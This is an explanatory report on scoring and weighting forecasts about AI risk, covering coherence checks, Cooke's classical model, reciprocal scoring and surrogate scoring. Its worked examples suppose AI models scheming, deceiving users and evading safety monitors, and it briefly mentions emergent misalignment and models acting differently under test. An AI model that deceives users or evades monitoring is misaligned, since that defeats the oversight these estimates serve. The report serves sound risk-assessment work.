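The conditional checks did best on both sets of questions. A model can satisfy the negation rule just by detecting the word "not". To satisfy the conditional product rule, it has to estimate a probability under an assumed condition and give numbers that multiply correctly, which seems closer to what forecasting involves.

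The 0.92 correlation probably overstates the relationship. It is the highest of 40 correlations, one for each combination of ten checks, two question sets and two measures of incoherence, and each is based on at most 15 combinations of model and instructions. Part of the correlation also arises because stronger models tend to be better at everything. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because errors on a general knowledge test correlated less strongly with the Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38. But the correlation is between different forecasters, so it gives little reason to think that a single forecaster's more coherent estimates are more accurate than its other estimates.

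All of these questions resolved within months. For longer horizons, Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 checks on 900 questions that resolve by 2028, such as whether Switzerland will hold a referendum on joining the European Union. Anyone can measure models' coherence on these questions now and see in 2028 whether the more coherent models were also more accurate. In their test on this set, GPT-4o failed 66% of the conditional product checks but only 7% of the consequence checks.

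### Whether making forecasts coherent improves them

If coherent forecasters tend to be more accurate, making an incoherent forecast coherent might improve its accuracy. Paleka and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o-mini. Their program generated questions related to an original question, asked the model for the probabilities of all of them, and replaced its answer to the original with the value that the bettor in the arbitrage measure would choose.

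The model became more coherent on whichever rule the program enforced, but not reliably more accurate. On the news questions, enforcing the negation rule four times cut the average negation violation from 0.036 to 0.004, but the Brier score worsened from 0.185 to 0.201 and violations of the conditional product rule doubled. Enforcing agreement between paraphrases improved the Brier score slightly, to 0.175, and enforcing total probability improved it to 0.173. These mixed results are consistent with the guaranteed gain, which applies to the total score on all the related questions, because the researchers scored only the original question. If a model answers a question well and its negation badly, averaging the two makes the good answer worse.

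Training can also improve accuracy while making some kinds of incoherence worse. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on about 52,000 questions drawn from news reports. They used reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, and rewarded the model for correct answers and well-judged confidence but not for coherence. The trained model forecast new events more accurately, and on the checks for 2028 its violations fell by 67% for the consequence rule and 15% for the conditional product. Its negation violations rose by 46%, so a team that judged the two versions by negation alone would have preferred the less accurate one. Across all ten checks, violations fell by 15% according to the paper's detailed results, although its main text gives 44%.

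More recent work has had better results by using the reasons behind each forecast. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, a paper from MIT and the investment firm Bridgewater, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) used one AI model to write several questions related to each original question: its negation, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must occur, and a series of broader and narrower versions. Another model, GPT-5.1, used a search engine to answer each question separately and gave its reasons. A smaller model, which the researchers had trained on questions with known outcomes, then read all the answers and reasons together and revised the probabilities.

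On 1,587 test questions, the average Brier score improved by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138, and each kind of violation fell by 82% to 90%. The researchers also tried removing parts of the method and compared it with simpler ones. In the table below, "violations" means cases where the probabilities of a statement and its negation, or of a set of alternatives, don't add up to 100%.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations |
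|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% |
| Without a penalty for incoherence in training | −9.7% | −52% |
| With ten answers to the same question instead of related questions | −8.9% | −58% |
| Without the reasons | −2.7% | −82% |
| Plain average of ten answers to the same question | −6.6% | −42% |
| Nearest coherent set of numbers | −2.8% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to make the numbers coherent | +4.0% | −100% |

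The method lost most of its gain in accuracy without the reasons, but none of it without the penalty for incoherence. The two methods that achieved perfect coherence either barely improved accuracy or reduced it. The related questions seem to have helped mainly with coherence, since the model was almost as accurate when it read ten sets of reasons for the same question. The full method was more accurate than a plain average of ten answers, but not by a statistically significant margin.

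This suggests that a safety team that finds an inconsistency could use it as a prompt to compare the reasons behind its estimates. The team can't copy the method directly because it has no resolved questions about scheming to train a model on. Yuan and colleagues also didn't test the conditional product rule, which predicted accuracy best in the earlier study and is probably the most useful rule for estimates like Dana's.

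### Weighting people by their coherence

Human forecasters also break these rules, as the superforecasters did when they gave conflicting answers about AGI in the survey after the XPT.

A team that combines estimates from several people could therefore give more weight to those whose answers fit together, a method known as coherence weighting. Each person answers a group of related questions, and the team gives less weight to people whose answers break the rules of probability more badly. Suppose two researchers put the chance of scheming at 10% and 40%, and the second researcher's answers are so inconsistent that she gets a third of the first's weight. The combined estimate is then 17.5%, compared with 25% under equal weights.

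Whether 17.5% is the better estimate depends on why she was inconsistent. If she answered carelessly, her 40% is probably careless too, and the team is right to discount it. But she may know more than anyone else about how training could produce a scheming model and be clumsy with percentages. Coherence weighting would then favour a colleague who is good at arithmetic over one who understands the subject. The correlations for language models may not hold for people, since specialists may differ in knowledge and numerical skill in different ways from AI models. A team that wants to use these weights should first check whether they would have improved its members' combined estimates on similar questions with known answers.

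The choice of rules also matters. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes the checks for negation, paraphrase and total probability. Weighting forecasters by those checks would give the most weight to someone who contributes no information. The conditional product rule catches this forecaster, because a 50% chance of A and a 50% chance of B given A imply a 25% chance of both, not 50%.

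### Coherent and wrong

Coherent probabilities can still be badly wrong. Suppose one researcher gives a 2% chance of scheming, a 10% chance of catastrophe if the model is scheming, and a 0.2% chance of both. Another gives 80%, 90% and 72%. Both score perfectly on the conditional product check, although their estimates of the chance of both scheming and catastrophe differ by a factor of 360. Any two of the numbers determine the third, but the rule doesn't test whether those two are accurate, so a mistaken belief about how AI systems behave can distort all three estimates and still leave them consistent.

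Passing the check is especially weak evidence if the forecaster could see the related questions side by side. A forecaster who has just written 25% and 30% can multiply them and write 7.5%. The answers will agree, but the third provides no new information because it was calculated from the first two. A team has to collect the answers separately to learn anything from the check.

A consistency check can start by writing each question so that it makes sense on its own, with the same model, dates and judges in all of them. A colleague who did not write the questions should confirm that the logical relationship between them holds. If one question is void when the developer never releases the model and another counts that as a "no", the answers may clash even though the forecaster made no mistake. Yuan and colleagues used an AI judge to screen their related questions, then read 150 of the approved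 groups by hand to check the judge's work.

The team can then mix the questions with unrelated ones and spread them over several sessions, without showing people their earlier answers. It also helps to ask some questions twice. In the experiment by Yuan and colleagues, averaging ten answers to each question removed 76% of the squared error on negations but only 21% of the error on sets of alternatives. Random variation therefore caused most of the error on negations, but much less of the error on sets of alternatives.

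The team needs to check each person's answers for consistency before averaging them. Suppose one researcher gives 10% for scheming, 10% for catastrophe if the model is scheming, and 1% for both, while another gives 50%, 50% and 25%. Each researcher's answers are coherent, but the averages are 30%, 30% and 13%, which are inconsistent because 30% of 30% is 9%. For the same reason, a team that gives different questions to different people can't tell inconsistency from ordinary disagreement.

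When the answers conflict, the team can show them to the forecaster together, ask for the reasons behind each, and let the forecaster decide which to change. The team should keep the original numbers alongside the revised ones. The revised answers will almost always be coherent, so only the originals can be used to judge how well the forecaster's beliefs fitted together before anyone pointed out the conflict.

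## Testing forecasters on questions with known answers

A team can test a forecaster's probabilities against the facts, and not just against each other, by asking the forecaster other questions whose answers the team already knows or will know soon. These are called calibration questions or seed questions.

The classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke and his colleagues proposed in the 1980s, is the best-established method that uses questions with known answers. It suits quantities that nobody can observe before a decision is due. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) lists applications to nuclear safety, food-borne disease, melting ice sheets and the long volcanic eruption on Montserrat.

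### How the classical model weights experts

Suppose a team consults two experts, Elena and Farid, about how often a new model will evade the team's monitoring program. A tester has unpublished results from ten experiments on older models and asks both experts to predict them. For each result, each expert gives three numbers that they think the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below, respectively.

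For one question, Elena and Farid estimate the percentage of test runs in which an older model evaded its monitor. Elena answers 20%, 30% and 50%, and Farid answers 55%, 60% and 70%. The true figure is 28%, which is between Elena's lowest and middle numbers and below all of Farid's.

The three numbers create four ranges. If an expert is well calibrated, then over many questions 5% of the true values will fall in the bottom range, 45% in each of the middle two, and 5% in the top one. The tester counts how many of the ten true values fell in each range.

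| | Below the 5% point | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above the 95% point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Elena | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Farid | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

The calibration score measures how surprising these counts would be if the expert were well calibrated. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out the formulas. If there are N questions, s is the share of true values that fell in a range, and p is the expected share, the tester adds up over the four ranges:

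T = 2N × Σ s ln(s / p)

T is zero if the shares match exactly. The calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by chance, which the tester looks up in the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. Elena's T is 0.89, so her score is 0.83. Farid's is 10.6, so his score is 0.014. (This doesn't mean that there is a 1.4% chance that he is well calibrated. It means that a well-calibrated expert would do this badly about 1.4% of the time.)

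An expert can get a respectable calibration score by giving very wide ranges, which tell the team little. The model therefore also calculates an information score for each question:

I = Σ p ln(p / r)

Here r is the share of the scale that a range takes up. The scale spans every number the experts gave and the true value, plus 10% of that span at each end, so for this question it runs from 15% to 75%. Elena's range from 20% to 30% takes up a sixth of the scale, but she gives it 45% of her probability. Her four terms add up to 0.45. Farid's ranges are narrower, and his terms add up to 1.05. Suppose these are also their averages over the ten questions.

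Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores.

| Expert | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elena | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.373 | 96% |
| Farid | 0.014 | 1.05 | 0.015 | 4% |

Analysts usually also set a cut-off and give no weight to experts whose calibration score is below it. They try different cut-offs, score each resulting combined forecast as if it came from one more expert, and keep the cut-off whose combined forecast has the highest product.

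Suppose Elena thinks there is a 10% chance that the new model will evade its monitor in more than half of the test runs, and Farid thinks there is a 50% chance. Averaging their estimates with equal weights gives 30%, and using the performance weights gives 11.5%.

Farid's narrow ranges hardly help him, because calibration scores vary far more than information scores. Colson and Cooke (2017) report in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* that calibration scores typically vary by a factor of about 10,000 within a panel of five experts answering ten questions.

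The team has to average the experts' probabilities, not the three numbers each expert gave. If one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the endpoints gives a range of 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely. Cooke and colleagues call averaging the numbers a common and rather severe mistake.

### Whether the weights improve the forecasts

Farid's result is not unusual. Cooke and colleagues collected 49 professional studies from after 2006, and about three-quarters of the 530 experts in them had calibration scores below 0.05, so performance weights often depend on very few people. In *Palliative Non-Operative Management in Geriatric Hip Fracture Patients*, nine participants answered 14 calibration questions before estimating how likely various patients were to die within 30 days. Two surgical residents received 93% of the weight. Across the patients, the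 estimates ranged from 20.7% to 62.7% with equal weights and from 11.9% to 50.8% with performance weights.

Early support for such weights was weak, because researchers tested them on the same questions they had used to set them. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes a comparison in which performance weights beat equal weights in 44 of 45 studies, and raises this objection to it. In *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, Clemen (2008) asked how well the method performs on questions not used to set the weights. Cooke (2008) called this the most important issue Clemen raised.

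Researchers can rarely observe the target quantities, so they hold back some of the calibration questions for testing instead. Clemen removed one question at a time, recalculated the weights and predicted the missing answer. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily have been chance. According to Colson and Cooke, Lin and Cheng then used the same approach and found a significant advantage across 28 studies but no significant advantage across 40.

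Colson and Cooke argue that testing performance weights by removing one question at a time is biased against them. Suppose one expert says a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads, another says 20%, and it lands heads five times and tails five times. Weighting the experts by how well they predicted the tosses gives them equal weights and a combined forecast of 50%. If one tail is removed, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the combined forecast gives the removed tail only a 32% chance. A removed head also gets a 32% chance, because the second expert then has the larger weight, so the test penalises performance weights whichever toss is removed.

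They instead used 80% of the questions to set the weights and the other 20% to test them, and averaged the results over every possible split. Performance weights did better in 26 of 33 studies. Cooke and colleagues later extended the set to 49 studies, and performance weights did better in 42. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of so many wins would be less than one in a million.

These wins are measured by the product of calibration and information, and the gain comes from information. On the held-out questions, performance weights scored worse on calibration than equal weights, averaging 0.43 against 0.54. Colson and Cooke found that performance weights roughly doubled the information score, which corresponds to halving the width of the 90% range. A safety team that worries mainly about overconfidence may not want to give up calibration for narrower ranges. Cooke co-wrote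 both papers, and his method is judged by the score it is designed to maximise.

Forecasts can also be judged by how close the median of the combined forecast came to the true value. Averaging the experts' medians gave typical errors 1.65 times as large as performance weighting and 1.46 times as large as equal weighting of the full distributions. Performance weighting therefore reduced the error by only about 12% compared with equal weighting of the distributions, and no questions were held out for this comparison. Most of the improvement came from asking experts for ranges and combining the full distributions, which a team can do without any calibration questions.

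Better evidence that experts really differ comes from a shuffling test. For each study, Cooke and colleagues randomly reassigned the panel's answers 1,000 times, so that an imaginary expert might have one person's answer to the first question and another's to the second. If good and bad scores were just luck, about 2 of the 49 real panels should have had an average calibration score in the top 5% of their shuffled versions, but 20 did. The researchers estimate that luck might explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels. The test shows that some people are consistently better across the calibration questions in a study, but not that they will also be better on the target questions.

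### Too few questions, and too alike

Critics also doubt that a short test can identify the better experts. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) reports Bolger and Rowe's objection that ten questions are too few to tell whether an expert is calibrated, and that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments. Cooke replied in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015) that their critique did not use the extensive public data on how experts perform.

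The critics seem to be right about the weights given to individual experts, even if performance weighting helps on average. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 calibration questions, Cooke and colleagues tried every way of holding back three questions. Eight experts got some weight in at least one version, and seven of those eight had all the weight in one version and none in another.

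The calibration score also assumes that the answers are independent, which they probably would not be if all ten of Farid's questions were about models from one developer. In Calleo's simulations, up to 68% of well-calibrated experts failed the usual score's threshold because of this kind of dependence, although the threshold was meant to reject only 5%. Some experts in the 49 studies may therefore have scored poorly because of the choice of questions.

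Calleo's simplest correction replaces the number of questions with the number of independent questions that would carry the same information. In three social-science studies, 18 to 21 questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. If Farid's ten questions were equivalent to six independent ones, his T would fall from 10.6 to 6.4 and his calibration score would rise from 0.014 to 0.095. If the same correction were also applied to Elena, Farid's weight would rise from 4% to 20%.

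Adding questions of the same kind brings diminishing returns. Calleo shows that if every pair of questions has an underlying correlation of at least 0.25, any number of them are worth at most about 15 independent questions. A team would learn more from ten experiments on different models and behaviours than from fifty variations of one experiment.

Clemen also asked whether the method gives experts an incentive to report each belief honestly. A calibration score is calculated from all the answers together, so an expert can sometimes improve it by giving a dishonest one. For example, an expert who has given nine safe ranges could deliberately miss on the tenth to bring the counts closer to the expected shares. Colson and Cooke reply that, with a suitable cut-off, honesty gives the best expected score in the long run. They also object to adding up a proper score such as the Brier score over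 all the questions, because someone who gives every coin toss a 50% chance of heads gets the same total whether the coin lands heads 50 times or 100 times out of 100. But a forecaster who noticed the coin's bias would score much better, so the Brier score still works for comparing people, and a team can calculate it alongside the calibration score.

### Choosing questions that resemble the target

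Calibration questions help only if people who do well on them also do well on the target questions. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* describes an early experiment in which teachers at a technical training institution had significantly better calibration and information scores than their students on technical questions, but the two groups did about equally well on subjects outside the teachers' field. A general-knowledge quiz would have missed the difference. Practising on trivia can teach people that their 90% ranges are too narrow, but it won't show whose judgment of AI systems to trust.

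Some skill does carry over. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied Cooke's weights to a panel of language models. A single weight per model worked well when the model was about equally reliable in every subject. Separate weights for each subject gave the best balance of accuracy, calibration and robustness to bad panel members, but they were more stable when there were more calibration questions, so a team has to choose between a few closely matched questions and many loosely matched ones. The evidence from people in AI safety is not encouraging about loose matches, since the two groups in the XPT were about equally accurate on near-term questions but still disagreed widely about extinction.

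Researchers in other fields have found calibration questions that closely match the questions they want to answer. *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* used past changes in food prices as calibration questions for forecasting prices after Brexit. For a study of how people catch food-borne illnesses, researchers asked how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016, and the answer was 200. *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food* describes the ideal question as one whose answer is not yet known but will be later. The experts should not know the value, but they should know enough to give a sensible range that contains it.

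Cooke and colleagues suggest thinking of the target as the result of an experiment that is possible in principle but not in practice. This often brings to mind similar experiments that somebody has already done but not published. For the team worried about scheming, the impractical experiment would be to deploy the new model in thousands of companies and watch for years. Similar but practical experiments would include testing whether smaller models evade a monitor, whether they behave differently when they can tell they are being tested, and whether extra safety training changes either result.

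These are much closer to unresolved safety questions than trivia is, but they still differ in important ways. Tests of today's models do not involve a model that can hide its aims from the researchers. Most experiments also measure things that happen fairly often, so predicting their results well is little evidence that someone can tell a 1% risk from a 0.01% one.

### Predicting the results of AI experiments

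METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, collected such predictions in a trial of AI coding tools (Becker, Rush et al., 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). It recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. METR then decided at random whether to allow AI for each task.

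They also asked experts in economics and machine learning to predict the overall result, after telling them about the design, the projects and the developers' experience with AI. The last column of the table applies each figure to a task that takes an hour without AI.

| Source of the figure | Change in time when AI is allowed | One-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| Economics experts' prediction | −39% | 37 minutes |
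| Machine learning experts' prediction | −38% | 37 minutes |
| Developers' prediction | −24% | 46 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 48 minutes |
| Measured result | +19% | 71 minutes |

Every group got the direction of the effect wrong. The developers still believed that AI had saved them time after finishing the work, so daily use had not corrected their view. A safety researcher's impression of a model after months of working with it may be similarly unreliable until someone checks it against measurements.

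The trial is weaker evidence about calibration. The experts predicted a single figure, which doesn't distinguish an expert who expected −39% but gave a 10% chance to any slowdown from one who ruled a slowdown out, though the first would have been less wrong. The trial is also only one calibration question, however many people predict its result. Becker and colleagues stress that their result concerns experienced developers working on large, mature projects with the tools of early 2025, and that later tools might well speed up the same people. Such a speedup would not make the experts' predictions correct, because they were about this trial.

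Some of the most important results in AI safety are hard to predict because nobody planned to look for them. "Emergent misalignment" is the finding that training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure computer code, can make it behave badly in many unrelated ways. According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), researchers found it by accident. After such a discovery, researchers can still describe the experiment to colleagues who have not heard the result and ask them to predict it. But the colleagues may predict something dramatic because they assume nobody would ask about a boring result. Including several experiments that turned out as expected would make it harder for them to guess the result from the fact that they were asked.

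Language models can also predict research results. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on past results to predict which of two research ideas would work better, and let it search for related papers. On ideas about language processing, it chose correctly 64.4% of the time, well ahead of 25 human experts. To check whether it was just recalling published results, the researchers also tested it on unpublished ideas, where it was right 63.6% of the time. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small models with similar training matched or beat much larger ones, but warns that its data, taken from public leaderboards, may contain errors.

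Picking the better of two ideas tests discrimination, not calibration, and the ideas mostly aimed to improve performance rather than safety. Such a system could still give a safety team a useful baseline. If the team can't predict the results of its own experiments better than a language model relying only on the literature, the team's estimates on harder questions deserve less deference.

### Estimating the risk of misuse

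The classical model is easier to apply to the misuse of AI than to scheming, because more of the relevant quantities are observable. For example, a team estimating how much AI will increase the yearly damage from ransomware can ask experts separately for the number of groups attempting attacks, the share of attacks that succeed and the average loss, each with and without help from AI.

Last year's figures for the same quantities can serve as calibration questions if they are not yet public. These questions test whether the experts understand ransomware, but not whether they understand what AI adds to it. To test that, the team needs trials that randomly assign access to AI, as METR's did, and measure how well people with and without it carry out a harmless stand-in for part of an attack. Becker and colleagues note that similar studies of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks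 have had mixed results, so the results of such trials are not obvious and would make good calibration questions. An expert who predicts the number of attacks well and the effect of AI badly should get more weight on the first quantity than on the second.

Careful interviews and several rounds of discussion can improve experts' reasoning, but they don't show whether the experts' 90% ranges contain the true value 90% of the time. A published estimate of misuse risk should therefore state whether anyone tested the experts, on which questions, and how their scores affected the result.

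### Predict, seal, run, score

A research team can test its forecasting on experiments it already plans to run. It should choose at least ten, spread over different models and behaviours, and include some it expects to be dull. For each experiment, every member privately writes down their 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for the main result, with a sentence or two of reasoning. Someone also records a simple baseline, such as the result of the most similar past experiment. Members who have seen pilot data from an experiment should not forecast its result.

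The team then gives its predictions in a sealed file to someone outside the team, who dates the file and keeps it until the experiment is over. The team should also record in the file how it will analyse the data and what it will do if an experiment fails. Otherwise, it may later choose the analysis that makes its predictions look best.

Whoever runs the experiment should not see the predictions, because they may be tempted to stop checking for mistakes once a result looks right. The team has to score every experiment it completes, including those it never publishes, because scoring only the striking ones will make its members look more overconfident than they are.

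The quickest way to score ten predictions is to count how many results fell outside a person's 90% ranges. If the results are independent, a well-calibrated person will have three or more misses about 7% of the time and four or more about 1% of the time. Four misses are therefore a clear warning that the ranges are too narrow, but two are not. A person with no misses may have set ranges that are too wide, which the information score or a comparison with the baseline can show.

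The team should start by weighting members' forecasts equally and keep adding experiments to the record. Once the record has a few dozen experiments, the team can set performance weights using 80% of them, test those weights on the rest, and adopt them only if they do better than equal weights. Even before then, if half of the results have fallen outside a member's 90% ranges, the team should not assume that member's 90% range for the distant question is any more reliable.

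## Scoring forecasts against other forecasters

Calibration questions test forecasters, but they don't score forecasts on the distant question itself. A team can score those forecasts against a proxy outcome, which is a substitute for the missing outcome, such as other forecasters' estimates. A proxy outcome is available within days, even for a question that will never resolve, but a forecast can agree with it and still be wrong.

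### How reciprocal scoring works

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed paying forecasters for predicting one another. An organiser carries this out in four steps:

1. Recruit forecasters with strong records on questions that have resolved.
2. Divide them at random into two groups that can't communicate with each other.
3. Let the members of each group share research and arguments, then ask each of them for a forecast.
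4. Pay each member according to how close their forecast is to the median of the other group's forecasts.

Suppose two groups of five forecasters estimate the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100. Members of the first group say 2%, 4%, 5%, 10% and 30%, and members of the second say 3%, 6%, 8%, 12% and 20%. The organiser compares the first group's forecasts with the second group's median, 8%. The member who said 10% has a squared error of 0.0004, and the member who said 30% has one of 0.0484. A single extreme forecast can't move a median far, and because the target comes from the second group, nobody in the first group can copy or influence it.

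Finding forecasters with strong records takes a lot of work. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) advise that organisers with enough resources start with thousands of forecasters, ask them at least 100 questions that resolve within six to nine months, and keep the top 2%. Few AI safety specialists have been screened in a similar way.

### Honest effort and lazy agreement

Honest effort can be an equilibrium under reciprocal scoring, meaning that no forecaster can do better by changing her own strategy while everyone else keeps theirs. If a forecaster expects the other group to research the question carefully and report what they find, her best way to predict their median is to research it carefully herself.

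Karger, Monrad and colleagues back this up with a model. Each forecaster's research gives her an estimate equal to the truth plus a random error, and more effort makes the error smaller. She cares about the truth with weight α and about the prize with weight π. Her best forecast is then

f = (α × her own estimate + π × the average she expects from the others) / (α + π)

In the model, a forecaster knows nothing about the others' errors except that they average out to zero. Her own estimate is therefore also her best guess at the others' average, so she reports it.

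Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of catastrophe at 30% but has learned from earlier debates that most of the other group will say about 10%. If she cares equally about the truth and the prize, she should report 20%, and if the prize matters three times as much to her, she should report 15%. Reciprocal scoring works best when people don't know how they disagree, but the two sides in the debate over AI risk know this well.

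Rewarding forecasters for agreeing with each other can also produce an equilibrium in which none of them makes much effort. Karger, Monrad and colleagues imagine three forecasters predicting how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. They could say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win a prize only if all three give the same number. If two of them are going to say zero, the third loses the prize by saying anything else. For AI risk, an easy number to agree on would be the median from the most recent well-known survey.

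The lazy equilibria disappear if everybody knows that at least one forecaster will do the work regardless, and everybody believes that careful forecasters will reach the same answer. The second condition is doubtful for AI risk, since careful reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave estimates from 0.00002% to over 77%. In experiments with similar payment schemes, cited in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum* (Liu and Chen, 2018), participants reached untruthful equilibria more often than the truthful one.

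Karger, Monrad and colleagues propose safeguards against four ways in which forecasters might depart from honest effort:

- **They expect the others to be biased.** The organiser recruits only people with strong records, so that nobody has much reason to predict a biased answer.
- **They know something the others don't.** The organiser uses large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%.
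- **They don't make an effort.** The organiser requires visible contributions to the team's discussion and has outside judges grade the written reasoning.
- **They collude with a friend on the other team.** The organiser keeps team membership anonymous, monitors the discussions, and can add more teams.

The safeguard against private information is hard for a safety team to copy. If the other team has six members instead of 50, there is a 53% chance that they all miss the article. Some of the best evidence about AI systems is also confidential to one developer, so outsiders cannot find it. A forecaster who has seen such evidence will usually score better by leaving it out of her forecast.

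### Testing the method on questions that resolved

In June 2021, Karger, Monrad and colleagues tested whether reciprocal scoring makes people more accurate. After exclusions, the sample was 1,284 people recruited online. They predicted the 30 June values of ten quantities, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices, giving their 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles for each.

The researchers assigned participants at random to one of three groups. They told one group that $100 prizes would go to the people closest to the real outcomes ("Brier scoring"), and another that the prizes would go to those closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters ("reciprocal scoring"). A lottery decided the prizes in the control group. Another 17 participants, all superforecasters, competed on the real outcomes.

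The table shows each group's median error. The researchers set the control group's average error to zero and measured everyone else in standard deviations from it, so more negative is better. (The control group's median is below zero because a few very bad forecasters pulled up its average.)

| Condition | People | Error of the 50th percentile | Error of all five percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
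| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Brier scoring | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Reciprocal scoring improved forecasts of the 50th percentile nearly as much as Brier scoring did, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.40). Across all five percentiles, it produced about two-thirds as much improvement as Brier scoring, and the difference was significant (p = 0.03). People in both groups spent slightly longer on the survey than the control group, at about 44 and 41 minutes compared with 37.

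This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring motivates people to try. It is much weaker evidence about long-run questions, because every question resolved within four weeks. People had good reason to think that a careful panel would end up near the truth, and they could look up the current oil price and recent case numbers, whereas nobody has comparable data about the year 2100.

Participants in the experiment also gained nothing by guessing what other lazy participants would say, because they had to predict superforecasters, who were trying to win a prize for accuracy. On a question that never resolves, the forecasters being predicted have no such prize to compete for.

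The experiment also doesn't test calibration. The researchers measured the error of all five percentiles by adding up the squared distance from each one to the outcome. They give the example of someone whose percentiles for a temperature are 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 degrees. If the temperature turns out to be 75, that person's total is 1,125. Someone who wrote 80 five times, claiming to have no uncertainty, would have a total of 125. This measure isn't proper, since it rewards people for understating their uncertainty.

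In a second study, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 under 11 separate policies and two combinations of them. Most of these questions were counterfactual. The teams converged on similar recommendations, which the researchers say hold up well in hindsight. But two teams of similar people who read the same news could easily agree and still be wrong.

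### An error that everyone shares

Suppose 40 of a developer's 100 models deceive their users, but the test transcripts make all 100 look equally safe. Every forecaster in both groups gives each model a 10% chance of being deceptive, except one dissenter, who gives each 40%.

| Forecast | Squared distance from the other group's median | Brier score after a thorough audit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0.33 |
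| 40% | 0.09 | 0.24 |

The dissenter is the most accurate forecaster but has the worst reciprocal score. Adding more forecasters would not help if they read the same transcripts, because averaging removes only the errors that differ from person to person. An error that everyone shares stays in the median and looks like agreement.

### What the XPT's scores showed

The XPT's organisers used reciprocal scoring for the long-run forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the participants who were best at predicting other people's views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. This is a reason to trust the lower estimates if people who are better at predicting others' views are also better at predicting events. The institute treats that link as a hypothesis, which it plans to test by comparing participants' accuracy on questions about 2024, 2030 and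 2050.

A less flattering explanation is that people tend to assume others think as they do, so someone whose view is far from the middle will probably predict the others badly, whether or not that view is correct. Consistent with this, participants in the tournament described by Karger and colleagues who were strongly concerned about AI overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk. This error doesn't show that their own views about AI were wrong.

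The scoring formula can add to the effect. Suppose the true median is 1%, and one participant predicts 0.1% while another predicts 10%. Both are wrong by a factor of ten, but squared distance penalises the second 100 times as much. When most answers are close to zero, a forecast can be too high by much more than it can be too low. An organiser can avoid this by comparing the logarithms of the probabilities, which gives both participants the same penalty.

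A team that wants to try reciprocal scoring should ask each person for both their own probability and their prediction of the other group's median, so that dissenters can score well without hiding their views. The drawback is that nothing rewards the effort people put into their own probability.

In their 2022 proposal, Karger and colleagues recommend pairing questions in this way whenever the real answer is years off. They also advise trusting the resulting scores only if they prove useful in other ways, such as by predicting accuracy on questions that do resolve. A team can check this with the sealed predictions it already makes about its own experiments, by asking members to predict both the result and one another's forecasts. If the members who predict their colleagues well don't also predict the experiments well, the team has no reason to give them more weight on the distant question.

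### Proxy and surrogate scoring

Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for agreeing with a target forecast. Related methods estimate the score a forecast would have received if it had been scored against the actual outcome.

A proxy scoring rule replaces the outcome with an estimate of its probability, such as the average of the other forecasts. Suppose the average is 20%. A forecaster who says 15% scores (0.15 − 0.20)² = 0.0025, and one who says 40% scores 0.04. If the true probability is also 20%, their expected Brier scores are 0.1625 and 0.2. Both pairs of scores differ by 0.0375, so the proxy correctly measures the gap between the two forecasters.

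If the average's errors are random and average out to zero, they add the same amount to everyone's expected score and don't change the ranking. But if the true probability is 45% and everyone else underestimates it, the forecaster who said 15% will still score better.

Surrogate scoring rules, which Liu and Chen introduced, are for proxies that give a yes or no and are wrong at a known rate. For example, a quick audit might stand in for a thorough one. Let e₁ be the share of deceptive models that the quick audit misses, and e₀ the share of honest models that it wrongly flags. If S(yes) and S(no) are the scores a forecast would get from each true answer, the corrected scores are

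if the quick audit says yes: [(1 − e₀) S(yes) − e₁ S(no)] / (1 − e₀ − e₁)

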